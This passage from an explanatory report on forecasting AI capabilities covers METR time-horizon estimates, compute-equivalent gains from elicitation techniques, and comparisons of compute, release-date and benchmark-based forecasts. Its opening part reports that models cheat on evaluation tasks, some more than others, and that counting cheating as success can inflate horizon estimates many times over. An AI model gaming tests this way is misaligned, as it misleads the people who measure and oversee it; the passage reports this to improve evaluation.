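| 80% success required instead of 50% | About 30 minutes |

If horizons double every 4 months, counting the cheating as success raises the estimated horizon by about two months of progress. That is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

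Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the model's horizon by about 28% and GPT-5's by the same proportion, so the correction hardly changes the slope between the two points. Cheating is more likely to distort a trend, because some models cheat more than others.

The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR's June 2026 estimates run from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. This 24-fold range is equivalent to about 18 months of progress at a 4-month doubling time. A forecaster could use the same test results to argue that progress had slowed sharply or accelerated sharply.

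The range is so wide partly because the tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When a model fails many long tasks, the data show roughly where its success rate falls below 50%. But when it passes nearly all of them, that point lies beyond the longest tasks, and a few disputed attempts can change the estimate greatly. A figure of 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, is therefore mostly a product of the fitted curve. This suggests that the tests can no longer measure models at this level precisely.

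### Converting elicitation into training compute

Forecasters who work with training compute need a way to include improvements that don't come from more training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain for this. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a new technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, then:

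compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain in equivalent training compute was therefore more than 20 on those tests. On translation it was about 1, meaning no improvement, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

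Davidson and colleagues estimated such gains from published results:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 on factual questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
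| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost of training a larger model. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute for large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 21 months of growth in compute, and a twentyfold gain equals about 39 months. If compute grows faster, the same gains equal fewer months.

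These numbers describe models from 2020 to 2023, and Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any one of them. They ran no experiments, and when they checked step-by-step reasoning on somewhat newer models, they found smaller gains. Multiplying the gains together would also be a mistake, because two techniques may fix the same weakness, and a gain in arithmetic doesn't make a model better at law.

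Newer estimates cover reasoning models. Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 10 times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on tests of science and mathematics. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about 5 times as much pretraining compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). It also warns against relying on such formulas, because the benefit depends on the task. For example, the larger token budgets that McFadyen and colleagues tested helped much more on FrontierMath than on HealthBench.

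The gain from extra effort can also be small when the starting point is already good. *TasteVal* (2026) uses a related measure of how efficiently AI systems use compute in machine-learning experiments. A scaffold that gave Claude Opus 5 more inference compute made it 1.38 times as efficient as the same model at maximum reasoning effort. This gain is worth about 1.4 months of progress, and the scaffolded runs cost 53% more. The confidence interval for the ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

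*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that the gain from a technique can change with the size of the training run. Suppose a method is equivalent to using 2 times as much compute in a small run and 10 times as much in a large one. As developers move to larger runs, the measured gain rises from 2 times to 10 times without any new invention. A forecaster who mistook this rise for steady improvement in methods would overestimate future progress if training runs stopped growing.

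### Compute, release dates or benchmark scores

Forecasters can also extrapolate from parameters and training compute, which a developer knows before a model exists. But the relationship between these inputs and ability changes quickly, as the Densing Law shows for parameters. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the training compute needed for a given score on the Artificial Analysis index halves about every two months. That estimate relies on subjective weights, and part of the fall may reflect extra inference compute instead of more efficient training. Even if the true rate is much lower, a compute forecast that ignores this decline will soon be wrong. Outsiders also rarely know how much compute the leading closed models used.

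Release dates are public, and a trend over time includes every source of improvement. But forecasters can't use a date to tell a flagship from a small model released the same day, or to see whether the causes of past progress are running out.

The third basis is a model's scores on many benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues published a method of this kind, called observational scaling laws, in 2024:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks.
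2. Find the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the differences between models. Ruan and colleagues found that a single combination, the first principal component, explained about 80% of the variation.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a further benchmark from that combination.

A combined score works well for estimating how an existing model would do on a test nobody has run. To forecast a future model's performance, forecasters must also assume how fast the combined score will grow. The Epoch Capabilities Index can serve the same purpose.

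Pimpale and colleagues compared these approaches on 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to the older models and checked its predictions for the best newer models. Some versions first predicted a general measure of ability, either Ruan's combined score or Elo (a rating based on which of two answers people prefer), then converted it into a benchmark score. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

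| Starting point | Predicting the benchmark directly | By way of Elo | By way of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with the combined score gave the best forecasts for the leading models. But when the team predicted scores for all the models, release date was the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points compared with 6.8 for the combined score. This is probably because the full set mixes tiers. Release date is much more useful for predicting how good next year's best model will be than how good a particular new model is.

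The test periods were as short as two months, so the comparison is weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead. A combined score would still be too low if elicitation was weak on every benchmark, for example because testers switched reasoning off. Rankings may be affected less than scores. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which predictions of exact scores got worse when the scaffold changed, but the order of the systems stayed stable.

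### When strong elicitation overstates ordinary use

So far, the errors have mostly made models look weaker than they are, but strong elicitation can make them look better than most users will find them. This is partly because few customers would pay 200 times the normal inference cost to have a checker choose among 100 solutions.

Another problem is tuning for a benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best scaffolds for SWE-bench often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again. Those prompts help with a well-described bug but may not help with a vague request from a manager. A third problem is giving the system feedback on whether its answers are correct, which people with a new question usually can't do.

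The same number can therefore be too low for one purpose and too high for another. Starace notes that METR's original paper treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them. But METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability, because agents that could do many hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic mistakes when asked to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. These claims are compatible because the first is about what the model could do on the benchmark tasks with better elicitation, and the second is about messier work.

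Measuring ordinary use directly is also difficult. METR's study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found little or no benefit from AI. Its later data suggest that newer models speed up work, but some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to help. The later study therefore probably understates the benefit.

The right estimate depends on the forecast:

| Forecast | Estimate to use |
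|---|---|
| When a determined attacker could cause serious harm | The best elicitation an attacker could afford, plus a margin for later methods |
| How much work companies will give to AI | Default or affordable settings on realistic tasks, without feedback on correctness, and including the time people spend checking |
| How fast models are improving | The same protocol for every model, with a budget large enough for the newest |
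| Which developer or tier will lead | Equal effort on each model |

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for the margin in the first row, so that developers act before a model reaches the dangerous level. For example, if a 16-hour horizon would be dangerous and later scaffolds might double a model's horizon, the developer should add protections when the horizon reaches 8 hours.

Keeping the same protocol is hard because an old scaffold may understate what new models can do, while results from a new scaffold can't be compared directly with old ones. Rerunning some older models whenever the protocol changes solves this problem. If the new scaffold doubles every model's horizon, the old slope still holds and only the level needs correcting. If it doubles the newest model's horizon and leaves the older ones unchanged, the old trend was too slow, and so were the forecasts based on it.
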